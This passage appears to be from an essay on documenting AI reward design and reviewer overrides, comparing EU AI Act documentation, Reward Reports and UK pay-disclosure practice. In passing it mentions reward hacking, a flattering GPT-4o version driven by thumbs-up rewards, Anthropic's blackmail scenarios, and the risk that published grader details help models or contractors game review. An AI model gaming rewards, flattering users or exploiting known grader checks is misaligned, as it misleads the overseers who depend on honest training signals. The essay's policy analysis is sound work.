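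High-risk AI systems have a separate list of required documentation. The list, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, includes the main design choices and their rationale, what the system "is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and decisions about trade-offs. This wording fits a reward function well, since a developer who weighted readability against test results would have to record that trade-off. However, the list applies to systems in sensitive uses, not to general-purpose models as such.

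The Code gives the public no right to see the form. Each item is marked for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for companies building on the model. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only when the AI Office asks for them. The European Commission explains that the Office can do this on its own initiative or at a national authority's request. Nobody outside the supply chain therefore reads why a developer chose a particular design until a regulator asks.

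### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that covers the reward directly. A Reward Report is meant to be updated as the system changes and to record what the designers thought they were optimising at each stage, whereas earlier forms of documentation, such as model cards, describe a model at one moment. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents the idea as a tool for regulators as well as designers.

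A report has six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Several of its questions apply to overrides. Designers state which measures are part of the reward, which they only monitor, and why they leave the monitored ones out of the reward. They list known cases of reward hacking in the field and explain how their system avoids them. If the reward combines several terms, they describe how they chose the weights.

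The maintenance section has a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other documentation. Each entry gives the date of an update and what motivated it in light of earlier reports. Designers also name in advance the events that would make them revise the report, such as a safety measure crossing a set threshold or an audit demand from a group with the power to make that demand.

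A changelog might have given OpenAI's testers and managers a specific suspicion to investigate in the flattering version of GPT-4o. The developers could have recorded that they had just added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, and that it might favour pleasing answers. But someone would have had to foresee that risk when writing the entry, or look at the log before the launch.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote reports for four systems, including BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot designed to improve from user feedback. They corresponded with its designers and raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take it offline and who could veto its public operation. This shows that people can fill in the form for a real system, but not that a company would keep a report up to date for years or that doing so leads to better rewards. *Dynamic Documentation for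 AI Systems* (2023) later discussed the format as a model for documentation that continues after release.

The three documents differ most in who can read them.

| Document | What it explains | Who can read it | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report under the UK Code | How far the company used discretion over pay, and why | Anyone | Companies follow the provision or explain why not |
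| EU Model Documentation Form | Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model, for items marked for them | The Act requires documentation, but the Code and its form are voluntary |
| Reward Report | How designers built the reward, known hacks, and each change with its motive | Whoever the developer allows; Gilbert and colleagues publish theirs | No |

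### The costs of disclosure

A full account of an override can give competitors useful information about what a company trains on, how it detects hacks and where its models are weak. The FRC recognises a similar problem in companies' reports and accepts that some outcomes of board decisions are commercially sensitive. The EU limits who receives a model's documentation. A developer could likewise publish the fault, the harm and the general remedy, and show the grading code only to assessors who have agreed to keep it confidential. Outsiders would have to trust the assessors, but they would learn more than if the developer published nothing.

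Published details can also reach the models, because language models learn from text on the internet. A post describing how a company's grader catches hacks may end up in the next model's training data. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so that the models could not know about them. People might also use such a post. A contractor paid for each training task that passes review would benefit from knowing exactly what reviewers look for.

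A developer can reduce this risk by waiting to publish the details of a grader until she has replaced it. OpenAI, for example, explained its reward for the Nerdy personality after removing it, when there was nothing left to exploit. The reasons for an override are less sensitive. Knowing that a company wants medians to be correct for every list helps a model or a contractor do the work properly, and is of little use for cheating.

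People also invent reasons after they have decided. A reviewer may dislike a function, lower its score and only then look for a fault to justify the change. The fault may be real even if it isn't why she lowered the score. Colleagues can check her stated reason against her other decisions. Suppose she writes that she rejected the middle-position function because it fails on lists of even length, but colleagues find in the log that she accepted five longer functions with the same fault. The length of the code then looks like a better explanation. Colleagues can make this check only if the log includes the answers she reviewed without changing their scores.

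An invented reason does more damage if it reaches the model. If the developer turns the reviewer's note into training text, the model will be trained on the claim that correctness on even-length lists decides the score, while the scores reward long functions. The model then has an example of its developer giving one reason and acting on another.

Companies face the same temptation to adjust their reasons to the outcome, on a larger scale, because they usually write public accounts once they know how a decision turned out. This is harder to do with a dated entry written on the day of the override, before anyone has seen the next round of test results. When boards explain their directors' pay months after the year ends, their explanations lack this protection, however detailed they are.

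Strictly requiring reasons could discourage honest reports. If the OpenAI testers who had doubts about GPT-4o had needed to name the fault before anyone would listen, some might have kept quiet and others might have invented one. An override log should therefore accept "something is wrong and I can't yet say what" as an entry, with a date by which someone will look into it. Such an entry can justify delaying a launch or setting a few answers aside, but it is too vague to justify rewriting a reward or to teach the model anything.
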